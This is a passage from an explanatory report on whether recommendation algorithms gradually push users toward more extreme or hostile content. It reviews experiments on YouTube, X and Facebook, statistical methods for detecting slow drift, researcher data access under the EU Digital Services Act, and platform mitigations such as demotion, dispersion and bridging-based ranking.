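Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied video recommendations in four experiments with 8,883 Americans, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from four recommendations. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video that had just ended in the balanced version of the site, and three did in the slanted version.

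The slant changed what people watched. Liberal videos' share of conservatives' choices was 12 percentage points lower with the slanted version than with the balanced one, while their share of liberals' choices was 6 points higher.

Opinions hardly changed. Liu and colleagues measured them about a week before the session and again right after it, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The slanted recommendations had a significant effect in only one of the three experiments, the one on the minimum wage. There, they moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right.

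The fourth experiment tested Tufekci's idea of escalation more directly. In it, 1,032 people watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage. In some series the videos became steadily more extreme, and in others they stayed equally extreme. Escalation made no detectable difference, though moderates moved modestly towards whichever side they watched in both kinds of series. Liu and colleagues had to construct the escalating series themselves, because in the real YouTube recommendations they collected, extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

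Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, which is short compared with years of viewing but long for a persuasion experiment. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Many of those experiments changed people's opinions. If slanted recommendations quickly made most people more partisan, 23 minutes should have been enough to show it.

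The first three experiments by Liu and colleagues could not reliably detect drift as slow as that in the simple model. In the model, five videos move the user by 0.01 on a ten-point scale, which would be 0.001 on the scale used in the experiments. The smallest effects that the experiments could reliably detect were 20 to 40 times larger. The researchers acknowledge that months or years of exposure might have an effect, and that they could have missed a small group of susceptible people. For ethical reasons, they avoided subjects such as white nationalism, where critics fear the effects most.

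Some evidence comes from longer use of the real site. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led to more balanced news viewing but had no detectable effect on attitudes.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

The Meta experiments took something away from people who already used a ranked feed. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested giving a ranked feed to people who weren't already using one. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and a ranked feed that added posts by other accounts. That summer, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

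Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 3,760 had been using the ranked feed beforehand and about 1,200 the chronological one. Roughly half of each group had to switch. Gauthier and colleagues compared them with the people from the same group who had stayed where they were. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, and for the political attitudes a positive number means a more conservative answer:

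| Measure | Switched to the ranked feed | Switched to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Seeing investigations of Trump as unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All these political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

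All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant except the last, and none of those in the right-hand column are. Switching the ranking on moved people's opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back.

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small, but it shows in the percentage of people who held particular opinions. About 25 percent of the people who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. For negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, the figures were 41 and 33 percent. Many millions of Republicans hold these opinions, so the experiment found a shift to the right rather than towards extremism.

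Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the top 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17 percent of the ranked feed and 15 percent of the chronological one. The feeds differed more in the types of account they showed. Posts from political activists made up 27 percent of the ranked feed and 22 percent of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11 percent and 27 percent.

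Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain why switching the ranking off had no effect. People who moved to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and they would keep seeing posts from those accounts if they later returned to the chronological feed. To test this, the researchers compared the chronological feeds people would have seen at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had spent the seven weeks with the ranking than for those who had not.

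This would let the influence of recommendations continue after the recommendations stop, as in the earlier example of one recommended video that leads to a subscription and 300 more views. It also fits the simple model. In that model, a user with a β of 0.001 who sees 50 items a day, none of them above their current level, would lose about nine tenths of their drift within seven weeks. People who left X's ranked feed showed no such return, which makes sense if the accounts they followed kept influencing them in the same direction, but equally if the ranking had never changed their opinions.

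The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift. Only 556 people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. Among those who switched to the ranked feed, 12 percent followed a conservative account, compared with 8 percent of those who did not switch, a difference of about ten people. No one in the experiment switched the ranking on and then off again, so the claim that its effects persist rests on comparing two different groups of users.

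The ranked feed was X's default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, better educated and more likely to be white. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that a trait they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could explain part of it. Many people on the chronological feed had probably tried the ranked feed before, so even this experiment did not observe people using it for the first time.

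The shift to the right may also be specific to X in 2023. It seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare parties reliably. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the ranking promoted whatever was most engaging, which happened to be conservative content at the time. On another platform or in another country, the same process could push people to the left.

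### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version published in *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment that changed only how much political hostility people saw on X. The researchers wrote a browser extension that reordered the ranked feed as it loaded, so they did not need X's cooperation. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of opponents, refusal to cooperate with them and support for violence against them. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. By this standard, about 11 percent of the posts in participants' ordinary feeds were hostile.

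The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X during the American election campaign in the summer of 2024. Their feeds stayed the same for the first three days. Over the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group, which reduced the number they saw by 91 percent. For another group, it added hostile posts from the feeds of participants with the same politics, which raised the number by 23 percent. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed.

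The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer (range about 0.2 to 4.1) towards the other party's supporters than their comparison group did, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder (range about 0.2 to 4.8) than theirs. Both estimates are uncertain. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Most participants had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they are unlikely to have given answers they thought the researchers wanted.

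Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes with three years or more of the long-term rise in hostility between American partisans. Two degrees sounds like a lot by this comparison partly because the national average moves slowly. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the effect lasted. If people went back to their earlier feelings within a week, the experiment did not reverse three years of rising hostility.

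The effects on mood faded quickly. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. Extra hostile posts raised both by similar amounts. When the researchers asked about emotions again after the experiment, they found no significant differences. Participants' coldness towards the other party therefore lasted at least a little longer than their anger.

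The extension added an average of 11 hostile posts a day to one group's feeds, which had about as much effect as moving 85 a day down the other group's feeds. Nyhan and colleagues had raised a similar possibility, that showing people more like-minded content might increase polarisation more than showing them less would reduce it. But the added posts came from the most hostile ones available, so each may have had a stronger effect than each post that was moved down.

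The changes had no statistically significant effect on how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted what they saw. People shown fewer hostile posts spent 42 minutes a day on the site instead of 47, but that difference could be due to chance.

Before the changes began, hostile posts also drew slightly fewer likes and reposts per view than other political posts. This counts against the idea that people reward hostility with engagement, but the comparison left out replies, which X's formula weights heavily.

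### Why the results differ

The amount of hostility removed explains much of the contrast between Facebook and X. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts from feeds where about one post in nine was hostile, and they recruited only people who regularly saw political posts. The Meta experiments removed a few uncivil posts a day from feeds that were mostly about other things. The chronological feed also showed people more political and untrustworthy posts, which could have offset any benefit.

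If a feed has already shaped someone's opinions and the list of accounts they follow, removing it tests only whether those changes can be reversed. Guess and colleagues therefore could not rule out that Facebook's ranking had already influenced people. The asymmetry on X doesn't show that Facebook's ranking had done so, because nobody has run the opposite experiment on Facebook.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that leaving a platform should have a larger effect than switching off its ranking, since it also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. They cite a 2018 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook became less polarised. But the experiment's measure of polarisation included how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and their dislike of the other party did not fall significantly. When researchers paid people to leave Facebook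 or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election, polarisation hardly changed.

The two experiments on X also had different effects. Switching on the ranking changed people's opinions but not their dislike of the other party, whereas changing the number of hostile posts did change that dislike. These results are compatible because political opinions and feelings about a party can change separately. For example, someone can decide that crime matters more than healthcare without liking Democrats any less. X's ranking also changed many things in the feed at once, adding posts from activists and even more entertainment while removing much of the news.

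Seven weeks of the ranked feed left affective polarisation unchanged, which is harder to explain. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such feelings are too rigid to change quickly, but Piccardi and colleagues changed them within a week. The earlier audit by Milli and colleagues also found that tweets chosen by the ranking made people feel worse about their opponents immediately after reading them. These reactions may wear off between visits, or the ranking may have added too little hostility to have a lasting effect. An experiment that altered the number of hostile posts for several months could help decide between these explanations.

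None of these experiments measured radicalisation, meaning a path into extremist beliefs or violence. Liu and colleagues use the word for any shift towards one end of the range of opinion on a single issue. The closest evidence comes from Piccardi and colleagues and from the researchers who removed reshared posts from Facebook. Both teams surveyed users about their support for political violence, and neither found a significant change. Those results are averages over ordinary users, and detecting a rare effect on a few of them would take far larger samples.

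## Why is cumulative drift hard to detect?

Drift in one person's feed is fairly easy to detect by scoring every item for intensity and comparing the scores with a fixed starting point, but few people outside the platforms can do either. Even a clear rise in intensity does not show what caused it, and experiments that could identify the cause may miss drift that affects only a few people.

### Comparing today with yesterday

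Suppose the average intensity of one user's feed rises by 0.1 a day on the ten-point scale, as in the simple model. The user sees 50 items a day, and their intensities vary around the day's average with a standard deviation of 1.5. Each day's average has a *standard error*, or typical random error, of 1.5 / √50 = 0.21. The difference between two days' averages has a standard error of 0.21 × √2 = 0.3.

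| Days compared | True rise | Rise divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One day apart | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| One week apart | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 30 days apart | 3.0 | 10 |

Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they take it seriously. The rise from one day to the next is a third of a standard error, so 37 percent of the time the second day will look less extreme than the first. After a month the rise is ten standard errors, far too large to be due to chance.

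Someone who compares each day only with the day before could therefore watch this feed's intensity rise from 2 to 8 and rarely notice anything unusual. Comparing later records with the first week's would make the change easy to see, but only if the records include an intensity score for each item. Likes and viewing time would not reveal the drift, because the user in the model responds equally well throughout.

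### Adding up small differences

The standard tool for detecting slow change is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. It keeps a running total of how far each day's average is above a fixed baseline, after subtracting a small allowance for random variation:

new total = old total + (today's average − baseline − allowance)

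If the result is negative, the total resets to zero. If it passes a chosen threshold, the system raises an alarm. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, while small differences in the same direction add up.

With an allowance of 0.1 and a threshold of 1, the drifting feed would typically produce these totals:

| Day | Average above baseline | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
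| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The alarm goes off on about the sixth day, when the feed has moved by only 0.6. If the drift were ten times slower, the alarm would still go off within about a month.

A feed that isn't drifting would set off a false alarm about once every year and a half, so a platform monitoring a million people would get about 1,800 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 2 would reduce this to about 20 a day and delay the alarm for a feed that is drifting by only about a day. These figures assume that each day's random variation is independent of the next day's, which would not be true during a long news crisis.

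### One user in a hundred

An alarm can show that a feed has changed, but only an experiment can show reliably whether the ranking caused the change. If just a few users drift, the experiment has to be very large.

Suppose a ranking moves 1 percent of its users by 3 points and leaves everyone else where they were. The average moves by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 points. If users differ from one another with a standard deviation of 2, the number needed in each group is:

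n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.03² ≈ 70,000

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, which is called its *power*. The two groups together need about 140,000 people. If only half as many users drifted, the experiment would need four times as many people.

Suppose one user in a hundred moves a long way, and this changes average affective polarisation by 0.015 standard deviations. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues on like-minded posts, one of the largest so far, could easily have missed this because the smallest change it could detect was about 0.02 standard deviations.

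Researchers would need fewer participants if they looked for large individual changes instead of comparing averages. Suppose they survey everyone before and after, and unaffected people's answers change with a standard deviation of 1 point. Comparing the average change would take about 17,000 people per group. Counting the people who moved by at least 3 points would take only about 2,400 per group, because about half of the affected people would move that far, compared with about one in 700 of the others.

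That saving depends on large chance movements being as rare as a bell curve implies. A few people misreading a question could make the comparison unreliable. The study by Chandio and Nithyanand showed that ordinary variation between surveys can easily look like radicalisation.

A large platform could easily assign 140,000 people to an experiment, since it already tests new rankings on random groups of users. Getting them to answer surveys about their opinions for a year would be much harder. People who have grown suspicious of institutions may also be the least willing to answer, so the experiment could lose the people it was meant to find.

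### What else changes during those months

The user and the system change together. If someone's feed grows more hostile, an analyst cannot tell from the log whether the system changed the person's interests or responded to a change that began with, for example, a divorce or a new group of friends.

News also affects everyone at once. Suppose events push a user's whole feed up or down from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference between two days rises from 0.3 to 0.77, so a month's drift is only about four standard errors instead of ten. Seeing more items each day would hardly help, because the same events affect them all. Researchers could subtract the average for all users, but this would also remove any drift the platform caused in everyone.

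Most people use more than one platform. A boy might pick up a taste for contemptuous videos on TikTok and then search for longer ones on YouTube. Neither company would see the whole change, because TikTok's records would show only its beginning and YouTube's would show him searching for the videos himself.

People also disagree about how intense an item is. Pecher and colleagues used a language model to label which side TikTok videos took, and its labels matched human labels 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the topic. But they tested this on only 50 videos per topic, and the human judges agreed less about videos that mixed both sides. Judging how much contempt a joke expresses is probably harder than judging which side it takes.

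Random labelling errors do little to hide the drift. Even if they had a standard deviation of 1.5, as large as the real variation between items, the month's drift would still be seven standard errors. Errors that change over time are worse. If creators replace open insults with coded jokes that the model scores two points too low, a feed that rises from 4 to 6 will appear to stay at 4.

Experiments often lack a group that the system has not already influenced, which may be why switching X's ranking on and switching it off gave different results. Following new users from the day they sign up would be better, although many would already have used other platforms.

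### Audits that go out of date

Researchers who want to measure a trend have to repeat the same test over time, which is difficult on TikTok. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to reproduce two earlier audits of what influences the app's recommendations (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). They used pairs of automated accounts. One account in each pair behaved neutrally, and the other did something different, such as watching certain videos for longer. Each account went through four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart.

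The work took about nine person-months. The code from one of the earlier audits was incomplete, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. The older audit's accounts were set up to look for a sports event held the year of that audit, which hardly anyone would be posting about more than three years later. TikTok's web pages changed several times during the new study. TikTok banned five of the study's accounts before the end and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the test.

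In the older audit, accounts that behaved identically had feeds about 35 percent similar, measured by the videos' hashtags. By 2025 the similarity had fallen to 10 percent. Two feeds can therefore differ a great deal even when the accounts behave identically, which makes a small real effect harder to detect. The earlier audits also found that following a creator influenced recommendations most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer did.

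But TikTok may have ignored the automated accounts' likes and follows, rather than changed how much weight it gives to following. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the data TikTok held on their accounts, the viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only on the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected.

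Pecher and colleagues also used TikTok's website for their later audit, so their accounts' likes may have had less influence than they intended. Watching videos to the end should still have counted.

The choice of measure also made a large difference. With a strict measure of hashtag overlap, feeds in most of the European countries tested looked almost unrelated to American ones. With a looser measure, they were about 65 percent similar, compared with 80 to 90 percent among American accounts. A researcher could therefore report either a very large effect of location or a moderate one from the same data.

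Some of the tests gave similar results when Mosnar and colleagues repeated them shortly afterwards. An audit may therefore describe a platform accurately at the time but not a few years later. The researchers call for regular audits with published code and data, which would make it easier to distinguish changes in the system from changes in the videos people post.

Better methods can solve some of these problems. About two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, but most earlier audits used the website. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a way to control the mobile app and clone accounts. They recorded the messages that the app sent to TikTok while one account watched videos, then sent the same history from new accounts. TikTok treated these copies like the original. Researchers can therefore make accounts with identical pasts behave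 differently and compare what TikTok recommends to each. However, clones are still bots, so they have no tastes that could change.

### What each method can see

No single method covers every part of the loop between a user and a recommender:

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | How the system responds to behaviour the researchers choose | Changes in human tastes, and whether real people behave that way |
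| Data donation | What real people watched, sometimes over years | Often what the system offered but they ignored, and what they would have watched otherwise |
| Browser extensions | What the system offered and what people chose, including on other websites | Most use of mobile apps, and anything before installation |
| Platform logs | The recommendations and responses of every user on one service | Other services, users' opinions and the cause of a change |
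| Year-long holdouts | The long-term effect of a feature on the people who have it | Earlier effects, and effects that spread to people without the feature |

In *data donation*, people download their own records and give them to researchers, as Caleb Cain did. Data-protection law gives Europeans a right to such records. Donors may be unusual, because people embarrassed by their viewing history are probably less likely to share it.

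Researchers can use browser extensions to run experiments as well as to observe. Piccardi and colleagues used one to reorder people's feeds on X. But volunteers have to install the extension and keep it running, so following a large group for a year would be difficult.

A *holdout* is a randomly chosen group of users from whom a platform withholds a feature for a long time. If the other users drift and the holdout group does not, the feature is the likely cause. The platform needs to compare intensity or opinions, though, because a comparison of viewing time alone could miss the drift even after ten years.

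The most informative study would combine several of these methods by randomly assigning users to different rankings when they sign up, scoring what they see for a year or more, and surveying them several times. Only a platform, or researchers working with one, could run it at a large enough scale to detect rare cases.

### Asking platforms for the data

Outsiders have lost some of their tools for studying platforms. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) recounts that Twitter ended free data access for academic researchers in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. Even when these tools existed, they were of limited use for studying drift because, as Mosnar and colleagues point out, data collected this way can show what is on a platform but not how the recommender behaves.

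Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, now gives researchers two ways to get data from services with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts that anyone can see. For internal data, they need approval from a national regulator, which then requests the data from the platform for them. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the final decision for most of the large platforms because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

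Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions for access to internal data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data they request, use it to study risks to the EU as a whole or measures against those risks, and publish their results free of charge.

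The process opened in October 2025 and has been slow. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) is a team's account of applying for TikTok data on the first day. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not given enough detail about its independence or its data security.

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. There were still no approvals in mid-September, according to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes on a talk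 by the researcher Katrin Weller.

A study of drift would require an especially demanding data request. Researchers would need individual histories covering many months, which are among the most sensitive records a platform holds, and would have to show that less data would not be enough. Bruns notes that following people across several platforms would require a separate application for each platform. Researchers have also asked for data from the tests that platforms constantly run on their own features. These data could be the most useful of all, because platforms assign users to the tests at random.

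Applicants also have to work out what data exists. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns calls these "underdeveloped and highly superficial so far". The European Union's detailed rules don't require the catalogues to be complete, but they allow researchers to request data that the catalogues leave out.

Regulators can also demand data for their own use. In October 2026, Meta, TikTok and X lost a court challenge to demands from Ofcom, the British regulator, for detailed moderation figures, including how many users had been exposed to harmful content (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026). That figure could show how many people reached such content, but not what they had watched before reaching it.

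### How Facebook looked for pathways

Platforms can study their own records without applying to anyone for access, and Facebook did. Its staff compiled detailed logs of two popular users' activity on the site, as Pahwa (2022) reported in *Facebook Papers*. One was a chiropractor who joined in 2006, posted about holidays and sports, and promoted his clinic. Facebook banned him in November 2020, after he had livestreamed conspiracy theories about the American election and QAnon to nearly 40,000 followers. The company could trace his path over fourteen years, but it did so only after banning him.

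An internal Facebook project called Drebbel looked for such paths more systematically. *Identifying pathways to harmful groups about nudity* (2021), a leaked company note, describes how the project found "gateway groups", which made people more likely to join a harmful group later. The team trained a model to predict, from the groups a user had joined, whether that user would end up in a harmful one. It then recalculated the prediction after each new group. If joining a group sharply raised the estimated probability for many different users, the team classed that group as a gateway.

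The harmful groups in this note had broken Facebook's rules on nudity and sexual activity, not extremism. But the method can work with any set of target groups, and according to a comment on the note, the team was already using it to look for gateways to a militia network in Ethiopia.

Facebook's own suggestions seem to have played some part. Among people who had joined one of the 100 strongest gateway groups, 10.77 percent of those who saw Facebook's "groups you should join" suggestions later joined a group that Facebook considered unfit to recommend, compared with 8.78 percent of those who had not seen them. The suggestions did not necessarily cause the difference, because the comparison was not randomised and people who see more suggestions may use Facebook more.

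The team also suspected a feature that apparently suggested people to invite to groups. The team had a long-term holdout of people without the feature, and roughly equal shares of people with and without it ended up in groups unfit for recommendation. This was more convincing evidence against the feature as a cause than the logs alone could have provided.

Of the top 100 gateways, 47 were themselves groups that Facebook considered unfit to recommend. Facebook labelled 42 of those only after the Drebbel team ran its analysis, so the method could give an early warning.

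The main weakness of the Drebbel team's method for detecting drift is that it looks for sudden jumps. Suppose a user joins 60 groups, and each one raises the probability of joining a harmful group by half a percentage point. The probability rises by 30 percentage points in total, but no single group produces a jump large enough to stand out. The team already had the numbers needed to detect such a change, but it would have to compare each user's latest probability with the first one instead of the one just before.

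## What could interrupt a pathway, and who is being made to do it?

A platform can interrupt a pathway by holding back the most intense items, mixing in other subjects, changing which items lead to which, or changing what the ranking rewards. The experiment on X held items back by moving hostile posts down people's feeds, while Carroll and colleagues changed the reward by adding a penalty for shifting users' tastes. Each method has drawbacks, and companies have published little evidence of how well theirs work. The European Commission now argues that the law requires TikTok to do more. American courts disagree about whether people can sue platforms over their recommendations.

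### Demoting borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend borderline content less often, along with videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures or a flat earth. It expected this to affect less than 1 percent of videos. People rated samples of videos, and YouTube used the ratings to train software to find similar ones. The demoted videos stayed on the site, where people could still find them by searching or subscribing.

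In the simple model, demotion puts a ceiling on what the recommender can show, and the user stops just below it. YouTube reported in December 2019 that Americans were spending 70 percent less time watching demoted videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Outsiders could not check the figure directly, because only YouTube knew which videos it had demoted. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) simulated recommendations from more than a thousand popular channels. By early 2020, conspiracy videos were about 40 percent less common in these recommendations than before YouTube acted.

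Neither figure is a good measure of political hostility, since a video can express contempt for immigrants without promoting a conspiracy theory or coming close to breaking a rule. Demotion also has little effect on people who have already subscribed, and they accounted for most views of extremist videos in the 2020 browsing data. The change may have kept some newcomers from finding those channels, but nobody outside YouTube has the earlier records needed to tell how many.

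The main drawback of demotion is that platforms' mistakes are hidden. The eSafety Commissioner notes that platforms often do not explain demotions to users, and that even the best detection software cannot reliably judge a speaker's intent or keep up with coded language. A creator whose video YouTube has wrongly demoted may notice only that fewer people are watching.

Facebook went further before the American election of 2020, with 63 temporary emergency measures. One was to demote posts likely to contain hate speech or incitement to violence. In *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, Katarzyna Szymielewicz of the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon points out that this proved a platform can change its ranking quickly when it wants to. But outsiders still know very little about what Facebook changed or what effect it had. Szymielewicz objects to any single company reshaping the flow of political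 information without independent oversight.

### Spacing out similar videos

TikTok avoids showing a series of similar videos on themes that its rules permit but that could cause problems if someone watches them repeatedly. It calls this *dispersion*. In the simple model, mixing in other subjects like this stopped the drift much earlier.

Dispersion works only if the software groups related videos together. In the Dublin audit's "football" feed, for example, the software might classify rigid ideas of manhood, misogyny and right-wing punditry as three separate subjects. If a platform limited each theme to a fifth of the feed, five hostile themes could still fill it.

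TikTok has been unusually well placed to measure whether spacing works. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review that Bloomberg obtained. When the company introduced changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, it left out a control group of about 10 percent of its users. That group included Chase Nasca, who killed himself in February 2022 at age 16. TikTok had been showing him one video after another about sadness and suicide. In August 2026, American senators demanded an explanation from the company.

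If TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with everyone else would show what the changes achieved, as with the year-long holdouts described earlier. But such a test would raise an ethical problem, because withholding a safety feature from a random group of teenagers might harm them in a way that withholding a new sports tab would not.

### Adding exits

Another approach is to change the links between videos so that people can get out of an extreme cluster more easily. Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways*, label every video either harmful or neutral. They then imagine a viewer who starts at a harmful video and keeps clicking on recommendations at random, with a higher chance of clicking on those near the top of the list. The *segregation score* of the starting video is the average number of clicks the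 viewer needs to reach a neutral one:

score of u = 1 + Σ P(u → v) × score of v

P(u → v) is the probability of clicking from video u to video v. The sum covers only harmful videos because the walk ends when it reaches a neutral one.

Suppose that there are three harmful videos, A, B and C. From each one, the viewer goes to each of the other two 45 percent of the time and to a neutral video 10 percent of the time. All three videos have a score of 10. Now replace B's link to C with a link to a neutral video:

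| Video | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4.2 |
| B | 10 | 2.9 |
| C | 10 | 4.2 |

The scores of A and C fall by more than half even though their own recommendations have not changed, because viewers who pass through B now leave more often. A few well-chosen changes can therefore affect many videos.

Finding the best set of changes is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Fabbri and colleagues instead find the best single change, make it, and repeat. They aim to lower the worst score in the network, and they allow a change only if the list of recommendations keeps at least 90 percent of its original relevance.

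They tested this on data from the study of YouTube commenters by Ribeiro's team, using 105,143 videos with at least 10,000 views each. With ten recommendations per video, the network had just over a million links. The worst score was 718, and 50 changes cut it by nearly 80 percent. In a second test, on news articles, 20 changes lowered the worst score for unreliable articles by at least 60 percent.

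These are large reductions, but a viewer starting from the worst video would still need roughly 150 clicks to get out. If the chance of leaving is the same at every click, the probability of leaving within 20 clicks rises from about 3 to about 12 percent. The scores are also much higher than they would have been on the real site, because Fabbri and colleagues generated their own recommendation lists from the data, and most of YouTube's actual recommendations led to channels outside the study.

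A random viewer is a poor model of the people who matter most here, because someone who wants far-right videos may ignore the new link, as users did in Horta Ribeiro's simulation when they could choose what they valued. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that their network never changes, whereas real recommendations depend on the user and the moment. They also acknowledge that their method cannot detect a gradual rise in intensity, because it labels every video either harmful or neutral. Platforms may find the method more useful for identifying clusters that are hard to leave than as a complete remedy.

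### Asking people what they want

A platform can also give less weight in its ranking to viewing time and more to what people say they want, for example in surveys or by tapping "show less". Most users never answer, but the eSafety Commissioner points out that a platform can train a model on the answers it gets to predict everyone else's. The predicted answer then becomes another term in the score, with its own weight.

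In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger but not attacks on the opposing side. What people want can also change over time. Someone who has spent a year getting used to contemptuous videos may truthfully say they want more, so a survey helps most before people's tastes have changed.

In a survey by Ofcom, only 26 percent of users said they had ever used the content controls that platforms offer. Changing the design of controls can have unexpected effects. When researchers made a "hide post" button easier to find, people hid more posts but blocked and reported less. Teenagers who were told how a control restricted content became less likely to use it, perhaps because they wondered what they were missing.

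Turning off personalisation is a blunter option. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. These feeds list the newest or most popular posts, and no large platform makes one the default. Few people choose them, and many who do switch back. Szymielewicz says this lets platforms claim that users prefer engagement ranking.

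### Rewarding approval from both sides

*Bridging-based ranking* favours items that people on different sides of a political divide respond to well. Suppose that the housing dispute from the beginning has equal numbers of supporters and opponents, and that a platform can predict how many people on each side would approve of each video:

| Video | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Average | Product |
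|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 20% | 15% | 17.5% | 0.030 |
| Mocking clip | 40% | 2% | 21% | 0.008 |

The average ranks the mocking clip first. Multiplying the two shares ranks the explainer first, because a very low share on either side pulls the product down, and this works without a definition of mockery.

X already uses a similar principle in Community Notes, its system for adding corrections to posts. It displays a note only if people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. This shows the idea can work at scale, though choosing notes is much easier than ranking a whole feed.

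Approval from both sides of a divide is not always a sign of quality. Both sides may like content that shows contempt for a small minority that belongs to neither. A campaign for that minority's rights could rank badly because one side dislikes it. Platforms would also have to work out which side each user is on, and many people would not want them to.

The eSafety Commissioner uses "bridging" in a slightly different sense, to mean recommending items that differ from a user's usual ones, but not by enough to provoke a bad reaction. This is the simple model's mechanism with the direction reversed. It might gently lead someone back towards calmer content, but the platform would still be changing the person in steps too small to notice, and would now be doing so deliberately.

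### The European case against TikTok

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the serious risks their services create, including how the design of their recommender systems contributes to those risks. Article 35 requires the platforms to reduce them with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. These duties cover effects on public debate and health.

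On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached both articles. The more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it the For You feed recommends, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission considers this harmful, especially for minors and vulnerable adults, when the videos concern subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. The finding concerns mental health and body image, not whether TikTok leads people to extremism.

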